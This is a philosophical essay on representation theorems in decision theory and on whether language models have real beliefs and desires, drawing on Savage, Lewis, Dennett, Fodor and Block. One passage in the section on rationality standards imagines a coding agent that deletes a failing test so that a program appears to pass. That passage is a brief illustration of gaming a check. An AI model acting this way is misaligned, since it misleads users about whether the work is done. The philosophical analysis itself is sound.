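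and choosing D over C implies the reverse. No utilities fit both choices.

Daniel Ellsberg's example raises the same problem for credences. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black, which suggests that they consider red more likely. But they would also rather win $100 if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow, which suggests that they consider black more likely than red. Together, these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. A common explanation is that people prefer bets whose chances they know.

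Even these tests depend on how one describes the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than getting nothing from a long shot. If regret is part of the outcome, Allais's subjects need not have violated the axiom. Bradley considers this a reasonable defence of it as a norm, but counting regret makes the theory much harder to test.

The sure-thing principle also applies only if the agent thinks its choice has no bearing on which state is actual. Bradley points out that this is awkward for Savage, because we must know something about the agent's beliefs before we can use the theorem to infer them.

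Other assumptions are structural and ensure that the agent's options are rich enough to determine its credences and utilities. No finite set of choices can verify these assumptions. Savage's axiom about small events, for example, requires infinitely many states. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* notes that this axiom can be avoided, since Gul (1992) and Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) proved similar theorems for finitely many states.

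Savage also needs constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. Some make no sense. Life insurance can have the outcome "the policy pays out and I am dead", and a constant act would have to produce that outcome even in states where I am alive. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this kind of objection in a 1971 letter, and Savage replied that such acts were like construction lines in geometry, and that one can judge whether an act would be attractive without being able to perform it. I don't find this reply convincing, because I can't say how attractive it would be to be dead while alive.

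If a preference is just a disposition to choose, every agent has complete preferences, because an agent forced to choose always picks something. If a preference is a judgement that explains the choice, an agent's preferences may be incomplete, because it can pick arbitrarily between options it hasn't ranked. Adding a third option can sometimes distinguish unranked options from equally ranked ones. Suppose an agent sometimes picks *x* over *y* and sometimes *y* over *x*, but always picks *z* over *x*. If it ranked *x* and *y* equally, it would also rank *z* above *y*. If it still sometimes picks *y* over *z*, it may have no settled view on how *y* compares with the others. Such experiments can find gaps in a ranking, but can't rule them out when the set of options is unlimited.

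### What a finite record of choices can establish

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 exactly when a finite list of purchases fits some utility function that increases with the amount of each good. Suppose an AI agent has $10 a month for processor time and storage. In May, processor time costs $1 a unit and storage $2, and the agent buys 2 units of processor time and 4 of storage. In June the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 units of processor time and 2 of storage. In each month, the other month's bundle would have cost only $8. The May purchase therefore implies that the agent prefers May's bundle, while the June purchase implies the opposite, so no such utility function fits both.

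Afriat's condition excludes cycles of this kind, of any length. One bundle is revealed preferred to another if the agent bought it when the other cost no more. The purchases fit an increasing utility function if and only if no chain of revealed preferences both returns to its starting point and includes a bundle chosen when the next one was strictly cheaper. The theorem applies to a finite set of choices, and its proof constructs a utility function from them.

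Passing may be easy, though. If the agent had bought 8 units of processor time and 1 of storage in May, and the reverse in June, each bundle would have cost $17 in the other month, more than the agent spent that month. The purchases would have passed because they could not have contradicted each other. When data do pass, many utility functions fit them, including ones that differ on bundles the agent never bought.

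Afriat's theorem concerns goods that the agent is certain to get, so it can't be used to infer credences. For choices between gambles, a researcher can write each choice as an inequality. The inequalities are linear in the utilities when the chances are known, and linear in the credences when there are only two prizes. In either case, a computer can easily check whether a solution exists. When both credences and utilities are unknown, the inequalities contain products of the two, which makes this check harder.

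A finite number of choices also gives ranges instead of exact values. Suppose the traveller takes the original bet over a 55% chance of Cardiff but not over a 65% chance. Their credence in the bill is then between 0.55 and 0.65. If they take the bet with Bangkok as the prize over a 40% chance of Cardiff but not over a 50% chance, Bangkok's utility could be anywhere from about 0.62 (0.40/0.65) to 0.91 (0.50/0.55), a range widened by the uncertainty about the credence.

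### What a language model could satisfy

A researcher can describe almost any bet to a language model but can seldom offer it a real one. Ramsey's method already had this problem. Jeffrey objected that it relies on prospects nobody can deliver, such as sunshine tomorrow if a coin lands heads and snow if it lands tails. A person would have to believe that someone controls the weather to take the offer seriously, so the measurement would change the beliefs it was meant to measure.

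Bradley suggests asking people which prospect they would prefer to be true, and calculating their credences from the answers. People may be able to say which they prefer even if they can't state their credences as numbers. A model can answer such questions about any number of imaginary bets, including constant acts. But the answers are still self-reports, and a model might choose differently if the options were real.

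Models that work as agents do make real choices, such as whether to run a test or ask the user a question. These choices are better evidence of what guides the model's actions, but they cover only a small part of the preferences Savage's theorem requires. A coding agent can choose whether to back up a disk, but the theorem also requires preferences over acts the agent could never perform, such as one that preserves the only copy of a file in the state where the disk has already failed.

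Transitivity, independence and the sure-thing principle can all be tested with descriptions. Completeness is harder to assess, because a prompt that allows only "A" or "B" produces an answer whether or not the model has a preference. An even split over many runs could mean that the options are equally good, that the model can't compare them, or that it tends to pick whichever comes first. Swapping the order would help identify the last case.

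Ramsey also worried that proposing a bet could change a person's opinion. Resetting a model between questions does not fully solve this, because an offer can still influence the model's answer to it. Generous odds on the bill passing, for example, may suggest that whoever offers them expects it to fail.

Jeffrey and Bolker's framework fits language models better in one respect, since a prompt can state any two propositions and ask which the model would prefer to be true. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, favours the framework because it can represent an agent's beliefs about itself without requiring the agent to consider things it believes are impossible. But Elliott points out that choices reveal preferences about what is true less directly than preferences between acts. Such preferences may also leave the credences open, as in the example of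 the bill. Asking the model which of two propositions is more likely could settle the credences, but this would rely on the model's reports of its own beliefs.

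## Do choices settle which beliefs and desires an agent has?

Savage's theorem lets us derive an agent's credences and utilities from enough of its choices, but the credences are unique only if we make certain assumptions. We must assume, as mentioned earlier, that the credences obey the laws of probability and that the agent maximises expected utility, and also that an outcome has the same utility in every state. If we relax these assumptions, other credences fit the same choices equally well.

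### Credences from 1 to 10

The best-known example comes from Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000). Take an agent whose credence in each event *E* is *p*(*E*), and replace it with

*c*(*E*) = 9*p*(*E*) + 1.

An impossible event now gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. A credence of 0.6 that the bill will pass becomes 6.4, and a credence of 0.4 that it will fail becomes 4.6. These numbers break the laws of probability even allowing for the longer scale, because they add up to 11 while "the bill passes or fails" gets 10.

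An agent who used these numbers in the ordinary expected-utility formula would make different choices, so the rule has to change too. The value of an option becomes the sum of *c*(*E*)*u*(*E*) − *u*(*E*) over all the events, where *c*(*E*) is the new credence in *E* and *u*(*E*) is the utility of what the agent gets if *E* occurs. Since *c*(*E*) − 1 is 9*p*(*E*), this sum is nine times the option's expected utility, so the order of the options doesn't change.

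We can check this with the opening example's bet of two points to one on the bill. Its expected utility was 0.8 for an agent that cares only about points. The new rule gives (6.4 × 2 − 2) + (−4.6 + 1) = 7.2, which is nine times 0.8. Declining is worth zero under both rules, so both agents accept.

Zynda concludes that an agent can be represented as having probabilistic credences without having them. Anyone who infers that an agent has such credences because it can be represented that way needs a further reason to prefer the usual representation, such as its simplicity. The alternatives are to deny that credences are real or to treat them as purely qualitative.

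More examples are easy to construct. We could replace each *p* with 10 to the power of *p*, so that 0.6 becomes about 3.98 and 0.4 about 2.51. The agent now raises each credence to the power of the corresponding utility and multiplies the results. The bet gets 3.98² × 2.51⁻¹, or about 6.3, and declining gets 1, so the agent still accepts.

### When attitudes to risk are allowed to vary

In these examples the new credences are a function of the old ones, so the change can look like a mere change of scale, such as a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A rival attribution that includes a new attitude is harder to interpret this way.

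Suppose two agents have the same utilities but different credences in three states. The first has credences of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and maximises expected utility. The second has credences of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8 and follows rank-dependent utility theory. This agent values an option by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose this function turns 1/8 into 1/6, 3/8 into 1/3, 5/8 into 2/3 and 7/8 into 5/6, and leaves 0, 1/2 and 1 unchanged. Every event then has the same weight for both agents, so they always make the same choices.

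Both agents would pay the same for a ticket on the third state. The first thinks that state has one chance in six, while the second thinks it has one chance in eight and gives extra weight to long shots. Both sets of credences obey the laws of probability, so that requirement can't rule out either.

### When the value of a prize depends on the state

The two agents in the last example agree about which events are likelier. If the utility of an outcome can vary from state to state, they can disagree about that too.

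Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that a bill will pass, a credence of 0.5 that it will fail, and a utility function *u*. If we change the credences to 0.8 and 0.2, we can keep every option's expected utility the same by changing the utility of each outcome to 0.625*u* if the bill passes and 2.5*u* if it fails, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 are both 0.5. The same method works for any number of states. To change the credence in a state from *p* to *q*, we multiply the utilities in that state by *p*/*q*. The only restriction is that *q* can't be zero where *p* is positive.

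For a more concrete version, suppose that a pound will buy one dollar if the bill passes and four dollars if it fails. A trader in London wants as many pounds as possible and is 50% confident that the bill will pass. A trader in New York wants as many dollars as possible and is 80% confident that it will pass. They value four tickets as follows:

| Ticket | Value in London | Value in New York |
|---|---|---|
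| $1 if the bill passes | 0.5 × £1 = £0.50 | 0.8 × $1 = $0.80 |
| $1 if the bill fails | 0.5 × £0.25 = £0.125 | 0.2 × $1 = $0.20 |
| £1 if the bill passes | 0.5 × £1 = £0.50 | 0.8 × $1 = $0.80 |
| £1 if the bill fails | 0.5 × £1 = £0.50 | 0.2 × $4 = $0.80 |

Each number on the right is 1.6 times the one beside it. The traders therefore rank all combinations of these tickets in the same order, so their choices among them cannot show which trader is more confident in the bill.

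Lotteries with known chances, which the previous section used to measure credences, don't help distinguish the two traders. If the prizes are in dollars, both traders are indifferent between a bet on the bill passing and a lottery with an 80% chance of winning. If the prizes are in pounds, both are indifferent at 50%. The method gives the right answer only when the researcher pays in the currency whose value to the trader does not depend on the bill. Offering both currencies at once reveals a problem, because both traders prefer $2 to £1 if the bill passes and £1 to $2 if it fails. This violates Savage's axiom that preferences between outcomes do not depend on the event, at least with the outcomes described as sums of money. But it doesn't show which currency has a stable value for which trader.

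Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane set out this problem, which is more serious than Zynda's, in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). Replacing *p* with 9*p* + 1 never changes which of two events is more likely. But the choices of the agent we started with, who considered the two results equally likely, also fit credences of 0.8 and 0.2 or of 0.2 and 0.8. They therefore don't settle whether the agent thinks the bill will probably pass, thinks it will probably fail, or has no view either way. They do show that it considers both results possible. But if a state has no effect on an agent's choices, the agent might think that state impossible, or might not care what happens in it, as some people don't care what happens after their own death.

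### Notation or psychology?

In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott asks which of these rivals describe the same psychology in different notation. Constructivists think credences and utilities only describe a pattern in an agent's preferences. Realists think credences exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. Elliott distinguishes three kinds of realism by how much of the difference between rivals each treats as merely notational.

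| View | What describes the same psychology as credences *p* and the expected-utility rule |
|---|---|
| Numerical realism | Nothing else |
| Scalar realism | Credences multiplied by a constant, such as 10*p*, with the same rule |
| Structural realism | Also 9*p* + 1 and 10 to the power of *p*, with the rule changed to match |
| Constructivism | Also the versions with an attitude to risk or with state-dependent utilities |

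The philosopher Alan Hájek's response to Zynda seems to presuppose numerical realism. Hájek pointed out in 2008 that when we say rational credences obey the laws of probability, we mean probabilities as mathematicians define them, and 9*p* + 1 is not a probability. Elliott replies that credences are psychological states, perhaps patterns of connections in the brain, rather than numbers, and that the same state could have more than one numerical description, as a length can.

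Scalar realism allows for this but still treats 9*p* + 1 as a different psychology, because putting it into the expected-utility formula gives different choices. Elliott thinks this is too strict, and again compares credences to lengths. Under Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance stretched. If we replaced every distance *x* with 10 to the power of *x*, a spring at rest would have a stretch of 1, and the old formula would wrongly assign it a force. We would have to rewrite the law, but springs would behave as before.

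A rival is mere notation only if we can translate credences and utilities separately, and every combination of the two leads to the same preferences after translation as before. Zynda's example passes this test, since 9*p* + 1 works whatever the agent's utilities are. The state-dependent example fails because an outcome with a utility of 4 becomes one with a utility of 2.5 if the bill passes and 10 if it fails, so we can't translate the 4 by itself. Rank-dependent utility theory ordinarily fails too, because it adds a third factor, the attitude to risk, which can vary while the credences and utilities stay the same.

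The traders show why this test is sensible. Suppose the government fixes the exchange rate at one dollar to the pound, whether or not the bill passes. The trader in London would now pay up to 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it passes, and the one in New York would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it passes. The change in circumstances reveals that their opinions differed all along. No change in circumstances could reveal a difference between an agent with a credence of 0.6 and one with Zynda's 6.4. Still, fixing the exchange rate shows that the traders' opinions differ only if we already know that nothing else about the value of money depends on the bill. Otherwise we could explain the 80 cents by a new state-dependent utility.

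One could also try to avoid the problem by treating as real only what all the rival representations share. Zynda thought that this would leave only the order of an agent's credences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that we could then no longer say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, or is more confident than somebody else. Yet the size of such differences seems to explain behaviour. People hardly need to think before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would need a little longer to choose between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. Elliott's structural realism keeps these differences, because a feature can be meaningful on one kind of scale without appearing in the same form on every other. And if the rivals include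 representations with state-dependent utilities, they don't all share even the order of the credences.

### Lewis's argument

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that many attributions of beliefs and desires would fit an agent perfectly even if we knew everything it ever experiences and does, and everything it would have done if its experiences had been different. He argued that this holds even if we assume that the agent maximises expected utility and learns by conditionalising, which means that after getting some evidence it adopts the credences it previously had on the assumption that the evidence was true.

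Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, works through the argument with numbers. In the example, an agent has exactly the same experiences and behaves in exactly the same way in three possible worlds, which differ only in the state of a distant colony that the agent never hears from and can't affect. Its credences in these three worlds add up to 0.6, and the other 0.4 is for worlds in which its life goes differently.

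| | Colony is poor | Colony is comfortable | Colony is thriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attribution: credence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| First attribution: value | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Second attribution: credence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second attribution: value | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Third attribution: credence | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Third attribution: value | 9 | 6 | 3 |

On the first attribution, the average value of the three worlds, weighted by credence, is (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9)/0.6 = 7, and the other two attributions give the same average. Any evidence the agent could get either rules out all three worlds or leaves all three open, and anything it could do is compatible with all three or with none. Its choices can therefore depend only on the worlds' total credence and average value, which are the same on every attribution.

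But the attributions describe very different agents. According to the first, the agent hopes that the colony is thriving and thinks this the most likely of the three possibilities, while according to the third, it hopes that the colony is poor and thinks that most likely. Asking the agent would not help, because its answer would be more behaviour that all three attributions explain equally well.

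Lewis's solution was to rule out some attributions in advance. He held that we should prefer beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the agent's life, and that an attribution is never correct if a more reasonable one always fits equally well. The remaining attributions are called eligible. If wanting a distant colony to be poor is unreasonable, we can rule out the third attribution. Elliott notes that Lewis gave few details of these constraints and little argument that they would rule out enough attributions. They are also harder to apply to a language model than to a person, since it is much less clear what would be reasonable for something that learned from a vast body of text. But we don't need to choose between the three attributions if we only want to predict what the agent will do.

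The argument assumes that the agent's basic values never change. If they changed in a way that depended on its beliefs, two attributions that fit its behaviour today could predict different behaviour later. For example, someone might come to care more about a partner's welfare if they believed the relationship was loving. Elliott doubts that values change systematically enough to remove most of the ambiguity.

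Changing an agent's values while leaving its beliefs alone could also help separate the attributions. Combining the credences of the first attribution with the values of the second gives an average of 6, while the reverse combination gives 4.5, so this change could distinguish these two. It would not distinguish the first from the third, which are mirror images of each other. The experiment would require access to the agent's inner workings, which is possible for neural networks, as a later section discusses.

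### From behaviour to a ranking

Lewis's conclusion seems to conflict with the theorems of Ramsey and Savage, which derive a single set of credences from an agent's preferences. Elliott argues that they are compatible, because the theorems start from a complete ranking of options, which behaviour does not supply.

We can't tell from behaviour alone which options an agent was choosing between. Suppose a guest at a party opens a window. They may have wanted to let in air or let out a wasp. Perhaps they would rather have gone outside but thought the door was locked, so they didn't see leaving as an option. Savage defines an act by its possible results, so to know which act the guest chose, we already need to know some of the beliefs that his theorem was meant to reveal.

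Elliott's main objection would apply even if we knew the options and the agent was never indifferent between them. A choice from a hundred options shows only which one the agent likes best. To find out how it ranks two of the others, economists ask what it would choose if those were the only two. Lewis's evidence instead concerns what the agent would do if it had different experiences, and there may be no experience that removes exactly the other 98 options and changes nothing else.

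If the agent doesn't realise that the other options have gone, it will still try to take its favourite. If it does realise, its beliefs have changed, probably more than we wanted. For example, someone choosing dinner in London who learned that only two dishes were available anywhere in the city would suspect a disaster. They might pick the dish that keeps longer, though they would prefer the other on an ordinary evening. Their choice would reveal their preference in an emergency, which may differ from their preference now.

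Elliott accepts that small restrictions on an agent's options do little harm. For example, a researcher who offers someone two bets can usually find out which they prefer. But the theorems require preferences over a huge range of options, and we can't assume that an agent's beliefs would stay the same through all the restrictions needed to reveal those preferences. If we already know an agent's preferences, the theorems can still show how they relate to its credences and utilities.

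### Can preferences define credences?

Meacham and Weisberg reject defining a credence of 0.6 as having preferences that the theorem represents with that number, a definition on which nothing would be missing from the theorems. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, is hit on the head and acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay as they were. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities, though he no longer has them.

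A defender of the definition will deny that this could happen, because if everything Holmes does and would do still fits his old beliefs, it is hard to see what would make it true that he now has Moriarty's. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this reply relies on an assumption that the theorem does not supply, about how beliefs are connected to preferences.

They think that any such assumption faces a dilemma. If it is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. People violate the axioms in Allais's problem and sometimes have intransitive preferences. Many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. Saying that people approximately maximise expected utility does not help much, because rival theories such as prospect theory predict their choices better. Saying that the theorem would describe people's credences if their preferences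 satisfied the axioms does not help either, because nobody has evidence about what such people would be like. They might, for example, have state-dependent utilities.

If the assumption is instead a definition, this evidence cannot refute it, but it has little to do with belief and desire as we ordinarily understand them. Most people would have no credences, because their preferences violate the axioms. Anyone who did have credences would maximise expected utility automatically, so advising them to do so would be pointless. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, shares this last worry and proposes starting with credences and utilities and deriving from them the preferences an agent ought to have. This makes the advice meaningful again, but it no longer uses preferences to discover what an agent's credences are.

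A better response to the dilemma is to treat the theorems as methods of measurement, as Bradley treats Ramsey's. A thermometer can measure temperature without defining it, and can be useful even if it fails in extreme conditions. Likewise, Savage's method might measure the credences of agents who come close enough to maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg's evidence suggests that people often don't, but whether an AI system does is a separate empirical question.

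Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek gave a different counterexample in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagine a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest, but is indifferent between all things and so has no preference between any two bets. If such a monk is possible, credences can't consist in preferences. Eriksson and Hájek suggest taking credence as a basic concept that we understand through its place in our theories of belief and decision.

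Savage's axioms exclude the monk because they require an agent to prefer some acts to others. On the measurement view, this means only that the method can't be used on him. Lewis kept a closer connection between credence and choice by holding that a physical state counts as a certain belief because of what it typically does across all the individuals who have it. So the monk can be in a state that leads most people to bet on Everest, and Holmes can be in one that leads most people to act like Moriarty. But then an individual's own choices no longer settle what that individual believes. The proposal is also hard to apply to a language model, because it is unclear which other systems we should compare the model with.

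Economists tend to care less about what happens in the agent's head. In *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, Dekel and Lipman (2009) treat a representation theorem as an exact account of what a model predicts about choice. They distinguish these predictions from the model's "story", in which agents have probabilities in mind and calculate averages, and they don't believe the story is literally true. Savage's axioms are valuable because they show which choices would refute the model, and they showed exactly which assumption Ellsberg's urn called into question. By this standard the theorem succeeds in Holmes's case, since his old credences and utilities still predict what he will do.

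This is a good defence of the theorems, but it does not show that they reveal what an agent believes. Dekel and Lipman themselves think that the story matters for prediction, because a plausible one gives us more reason to trust a model in untested cases. For example, either trader's credences and utilities would have predicted both traders' choices perfectly until the exchange rate was fixed. After that, a researcher who had attributed the wrong ones would have made wrong predictions.

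The table below sets out which features of an agent its choices can settle, and on what assumptions.

| Feature of the agent | Do choices settle it? | Assumption needed, or reason it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| What it does in the situations we observe | Yes | None |
| Its ranking of options it was never offered | Given an assumption | Restricting its options would not change its other beliefs |
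| Which of two events it thinks likelier | Given an assumption | The prizes are worth the same to it in every state |
| Its credences on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ratios between its utility differences | Given several assumptions | It satisfies Savage's axioms and maximises expected utility, its credences are probabilities, and its utilities do not depend on the state |
| Whether it has a low credence or a particular attitude to risk | No | Both can produce the same choices once the decision rule is allowed to vary |
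| Its attitudes to things that never affect its experiences or behaviour | No | Many attributions fit, unless we rule some out as unreasonable |
| Whether its credences and utilities are inner states that cause its choices | No | Realists and constructivists can accept the same record of choices |

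## Are beliefs and goals patterns in behaviour or states inside the system?

Two researchers can agree about everything an AI agent has done and would do, and still disagree about whether it believes anything. An interpretationist thinks this behaviour determines whether the agent has beliefs, but a representationalist thinks two agents could behave identically even if only one of them had beliefs.

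### Beliefs as patterns

Interpretationism owes most to two American philosophers, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Davidson imagined an interpreter among people whose language nobody has translated. Suppose a speaker accepts a sentence whenever it rains. The sentence may mean "it is raining", or it may mean "it is dry" and the speaker may be wrong every time. The interpreter can't work out what the sentence means without knowing what the speaker believes, and can't work out what the speaker believes without knowing what the sentence means. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. He thought interpreters had to make this assumption, because something that nobody could interpret as largely rational would not have beliefs at all.

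Dennett distinguished three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One can calculate what its circuits will do (the physical stance), rely on its doing what its designers built it to do (the design stance), or assume that it knows the position and wants to win, and work out its best move (the intentional stance). People who play against a chess program take the intentional stance because the calculations the other two require would take far too long. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail from the intentional stance is a believer in the full sense.

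This can make beliefs sound like something the observer invents. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett replied that a pattern is really there if it lets someone describe the data in less space than a full list would take. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices, each from eight options. Listing them takes 3 bits per choice, or 3,000 bits. If a description of what the agent believes and wants predicts 95% of the choices, we need to record only where it fails and what the agent did instead, which takes about 430 bits. Even if the description itself takes another 500 bits, the total is about 930, less than a third of the full list.

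Dennett accepted that two attributions might predict an agent's behaviour equally well, each with its own errors, and that there might then be no fact about which was right. The rival attributions in the previous section are therefore not a problem for his view. Most representationalists would say that one of them fits the agent's inner states better, whether or not we can find out which.

### Why the test needs a standard of rationality

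Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, state the interpretationist test that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The difficulty is saying what counts as a good explanation. Lederman and the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied interpretationism to ChatGPT in 2025.

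Suppose a coding agent asked to repair a program deletes the test that the program keeps failing. It may want the tests to pass and believe that deleting one will help. Or it may want the program to work and believe that deleting tests repairs programs, or want to annoy the user and believe that deleting the test will annoy them. Any of these pairs of desire and belief would lead it to delete the test. We can explain any action by any desire if we are free to choose the belief that goes with it.

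A standard of rationality removes some of that freedom. If beliefs have to respond to evidence, an agent that has learned from millions of programs should not think that deleting a program's tests repairs the program. If attitudes also have to persist until the agent has a reason to change them, we can test an attribution on new cases. Suppose we tell the agent that the user has a second copy of the tests that the agent cannot reach. An agent that wants the tests to pass should now try to repair the program, while one that thinks deleting tests repairs programs should keep deleting them.

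The rigged attribution from the opening section, which assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the agent did, makes no prediction about the new case. It also saves no bits, since it has to list all 1,000 choices. Lewis's requirement that attitudes be reasonable for someone who had lived the agent's life also serves to rule out such attributions.

Attributing beliefs and goals to a system also has to predict its behaviour better than simpler explanations do. A rock behaves as if it wanted to stay where it is, but we can predict that it will stay there from its weight.

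Neither Davidson nor Dennett said exactly how rational a system must be to have beliefs. It need not be perfectly rational, since people who make the common choices in Allais's and Ellsberg's problems still have beliefs. But without an agreed threshold, two interpretationists can disagree about whether the same erratic language model has beliefs.

### Beliefs as inner states

The best-known representationalist was the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. He held that to believe that it will rain is to have a mental symbol that means "it will rain" and to use it as a belief, for example by drawing conclusions from it, or by taking an umbrella if one also wants to stay dry. A desire for rain involves the same symbol in a different role. Fodor thought these symbols have parts, as sentences do, which would explain why anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry.

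Treating beliefs as states inside the system makes it easy to say how a belief causes an action, because the belief exists before the action does. It is less clear how a pattern in behaviour could cause an action that is itself part of the pattern.

Representationalists need to say when an inner state represents something. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), most theories have come to require that the state carry information about the thing and that the system use that information. For example, a language model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" has to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers can check whether the model's activations carry this information, then test whether the model uses it by erasing it and seeing whether the verbs go wrong.

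A representation must also be able to be wrong. If flies trigger a state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally do too, we need a reason to say that the state means "fly" and is wrong when a bee triggers it. Otherwise it could mean "fly or bee" and never be wrong. The usual answer is that evolution selected the state for detecting flies. For a language model, the selection would have to come from training.

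### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that is still one of the strongest arguments against behavioural tests of intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them in a table. Whenever someone types a message, the machine looks up the conversation so far and sends the next stored reply. It would seem as intelligent as the people who wrote the replies, but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

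The machine seems to lack beliefs for the same reason. If we tell it that a bill has passed, its later replies about taxes, elections and the next day's newspapers will all fit the news. But no single state inside the machine explains this, because each reply has its own entry in the table, and changing one entry would leave the others as they were. If such a machine is possible and has no beliefs, then a system can behave as if it has beliefs without having any.

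A common reply to Block is that nobody could build his lookup-table machine. If ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that talks this well must produce its replies from something much more compact than a table. I think this is a good defence of behaviour as evidence, because in practice only systems with a rich inner organisation could pass a long and varied test. But it doesn't save interpretationism as a definition of belief, because Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle.

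Interpretationists could also accept that the machine has beliefs, which is less absurd than it sounds if having beliefs requires little. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, on the interpretationist view, a system can have beliefs without being intelligent or conscious, and that very simple creatures may have them.

Or they could say that the programmers' beliefs explain the machine's replies better than any beliefs of its own, just as a speaker's beliefs explain what comes out of a tape recorder. I find this the most natural thing to say about the machine, but it concedes that behaviour alone doesn't settle the question, because we have to know how the machine produces its replies to know whose beliefs explain them.

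Language models are not tables of this kind. Millière and Buckner note that the models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

### How the views judge language models

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, come closest to applying both views to the same systems. They first argue that language models meet five conditions for having inner representations, taken from the philosophical literature. A model's internal states must carry information about the world, cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

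One of their main examples is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without a description of the rules or the board. Researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. In later work, changing the activations to "flip" a square changed the model's predicted moves in line with the rules for the altered board.

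But representing a board is not enough for belief or desire, which on almost every theory also dispose a system to act. Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that chatbots have such dispositions. They ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. The behaviour of models in games suggests that the outputs may be, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive. This uncertainty affects both views, because a model whose apparent goals change with the wording of a prompt is hard to interpret as rational, and a representationalist has little reason to think that any of its inner states has the role of a desire.

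Lederman and Mahowald consider a rival explanation, which they call bibliotechnism. It treats language models as cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses, that pass on human knowledge and have no attitudes of their own. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" still refers to Shakespeare, although the photocopier has no intentions. Bibliotechnism can also explain the meaning of new sentences without much difficulty. A program that swapped names at random might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because its words and structure come from sentences that people wrote.

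Names that a language model makes up are harder to explain. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and invent a name for part of it. The name can't have inherited its reference from the training data, because nobody there used it for that part. If the model intended to name the part, that would explain how the name refers to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if interpretationism is true, such cases are evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The argument is weaker if naming something requires less than these attitudes. Millière and Buckner mention a proposal on which it requires only a more basic ability to have an object in mind.

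In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) take the most confident position, that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They argue that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so a good reason to think that ChatGPT answers questions is also a good reason to attribute beliefs and intentions to it. Their argument doesn't rely on a functionalist theory of mind, which defines mental states by their causal roles, and they doubt that looking inside a network can reveal its mental states.

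Cappelen and Dever are right that a model can predict text without being *just* a text predictor, in the way that Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player. However, I don't think their starting observations are such strong evidence. Anyone chatting with Block's machine would also report that it understood the question and answered it. Our ability to tell when something has answered a question developed among people, and part of what we want to know is whether it works on something so different.

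### The case that it is imitation

Deflationists think that all attributions of mental states to language models are misplaced. Some base this on what models learn from. Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, summarises an argument, made with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, that AI is a condensed form of human culture and not a developing individual intelligence. Others think that models lack something that mental states require. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* rests on the claim that LLMs cannot plausibly have the intentions their outputs would need to be meaningful. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that organisms can set their own goals because they continually manufacture themselves, which algorithms do not do.

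In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply to two common deflationary arguments. One is that the abilities of language models are not robust. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's, we suspect cheating or memorising. Likewise, if a small change to a puzzle makes a model fail, perhaps it never had the ability it seemed to have.

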